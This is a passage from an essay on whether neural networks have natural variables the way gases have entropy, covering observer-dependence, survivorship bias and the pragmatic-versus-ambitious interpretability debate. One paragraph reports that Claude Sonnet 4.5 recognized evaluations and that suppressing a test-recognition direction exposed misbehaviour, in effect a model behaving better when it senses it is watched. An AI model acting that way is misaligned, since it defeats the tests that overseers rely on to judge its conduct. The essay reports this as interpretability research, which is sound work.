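None of these results shows whether two networks use the same variables. Rotating a set of points changes their coordinates but keeps every distance and neighbour the same, so two networks could agree perfectly on all these measures and still use different directions. The circles that several teams found in modular addition are better evidence of shared variables, though only for one small task. Networks may also agree because they learned from similar data, such as photographs people chose to take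 and text people chose to write. That kind of convergence would be useful to researchers, but it would not extend to every possible network as entropy does to every gas.

### Whether natural variables depend on the observer

Pressure may seem natural to us only because we care about large amounts of gas. Martín Soto put this objection to John Wentworth, who developed the theory of natural latents with David Lorell. Soto argued that someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would have no use for pressure, since the pressure in a room is the same wherever that molecule is.

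Wentworth replied that observers cannot freely choose which details to track, because they start with what they can measure and can only decide how much of it to ignore. Once they know a gas's pressure, temperature and volume, other ordinary measurements add almost nothing to predictions of its later state, including the position of each molecule. This is because the molecules' motion is chaotic. In air, a small error in a molecule's direction grows roughly a hundredfold at each collision, so an error of one part in a trillion ruins the prediction after about six collisions, or about a billionth of a second. After that, even someone who cares about only one molecule can predict little more than that it will be somewhere in the container.

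Soto pointed out that natural variables then depend on the observer's instruments. Wentworth agreed but expected capable observers to end up with similar variables anyway. Observers often don't know what they will need later, so they benefit from tracking variables that serve many purposes and learning new ones when necessary. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they have built cameras that detect it. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for how similar the variables would be.

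Jaynes concluded that a gas's entropy depends on which variables experimenters control. Researchers have less freedom to choose the variables in a neural network, because the weights of the later layers determine which differences in the activations affect the output. For example, the labels "mine" and "yours" suited the Othello network's calculation regardless of which labels researchers would have preferred. Researchers still have to choose which effects they care about. A direction that determines whether a model refuses a request could combine several things that someone studying the model's tone needs to separate. Once researchers have chosen the effects, they can test by experiment whether a direction is sufficient for those effects.

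### A history of winners

Energy and entropy are famous because they succeeded, and studying only successes can make an ordinary feature look like a sign of success. For example, physicists used conservation arguments before they had a clear concept of energy, but such early usefulness is evidence that a quantity is real only if it is more common among successful quantities than among failed ones. If nine out of ten of both kinds were useful before anyone could define them, early usefulness would not help us tell them apart. The failures we remember, such as caloric and disgregation, are also a biased sample, because most of them were close to a success.

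Simon and colleagues mention that steam engines and aeroplanes came before their theories, and hope that deep learning will also acquire one. Their comparison has the same weakness, because technologies that never acquired a general theory come to mind less easily.

A fair sample would have to include quantities that were proposed but never accepted. A historian could collect every new measurable quantity proposed in the main physics and chemistry journals between, say, 1820 and 1850. People who didn't know which ones were later accepted would then apply the tests, using only the evidence available at the time. The historian would also need to decide in advance what counts as success, which is hard because geneticists kept the concept of the gene but split it, and psychologists still disagree about general intelligence.

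The case for the tests doesn't depend entirely on history, however. If a sum combines two variables with different effects, some cases with the same sum must have different outcomes, and this would be true even if entropy had failed. History is more useful for estimating how often the tests mislead people in practice. That rate is much easier to estimate with networks, because researchers can draw latents at random from a dictionary, test them all and publish the failures. Schut and colleagues came close to this when they reported how many of AlphaZero's candidate concepts failed their teaching test.

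### Does practical work need the concept?

Engineers improved steam engines for decades without the concept of entropy, so perhaps researchers can control neural networks without identifying the variables inside them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar case in December 2025. The company's interpretability team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and judging an insight by whether it helps with the task.

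The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for test recognition in the model's activations. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require a full explanation of the model.

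But even here, if the direction mixed test recognition with something else that affects misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team considers this unlikely in Anthropic's case but says it is important to check.

In a reply, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could plan the most important discoveries this way. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Newton and Darwin are also a selected sample, since many people followed their curiosity and discovered nothing important.

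*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argues for continuing to seek full understanding, because someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail and of applying it to future models that differ from current ones. The essay cites progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. A newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in small models trained specially to be easy to interpret, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One commenter objected that full understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail about the world than a person can keep in mind.

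PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, which announces a research group that applies statistical physics to networks, takes a position in between. It calls complete reverse-engineering "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making advanced AI safe. The group instead looks for the variables that matter at a particular scale, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

The pragmatic approach seems right for many tasks, especially when researchers can check the result directly. But decades of trial and error with steam engines could not show that every engine's efficiency had a limit, and Carnot needed a theory to show it. Similarly, experiments can show that a change to a network works in the cases tested, but to claim that a model will never behave in a certain way, researchers also need to know which variables control that behaviour. Nobody yet knows whether large networks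 have variables simple enough to support such a claim.

### What a network offers that a steam engine did not

Researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, and they know the exact rules that connect them. As Simon and colleagues put it, nothing about the learning process is hidden. Joule, by contrast, could not measure the speed of a single molecule, though he had very precise thermometers.

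Researchers can also repeat a run almost exactly. A network with the same weights and input computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Language models usually generate text partly at random, but researchers can fix the random choices too. Joule needed separate trials to allow for heat from the room, but a researcher studying a network can run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute the difference in the output to that change.

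Researchers can alter any part of a network, which is their most useful advantage in separating variables from mixtures. No nineteenth-century physicist could run the sufficiency test on a gas by holding its temperature fixed and choosing the speed of each molecule, but researchers can do something very similar in a network by swapping activations between matched inputs. They can also train a network on data whose variables they chose, then train it again from different starting weights.

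Researchers still have to know where to look, because a layer with 2,304 activations has more than 2.6 million pairs of neurons and an unlimited number of directions. Interventions can also mislead, because other parts of a network may compensate for the part that researchers remove. Google DeepMind's team lists this *self-repair* among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering.

Many researchers also can't inspect the internals of the models they most want to study, because companies keep the weights private, whereas anyone with enough money could buy a steam engine and take it apart.
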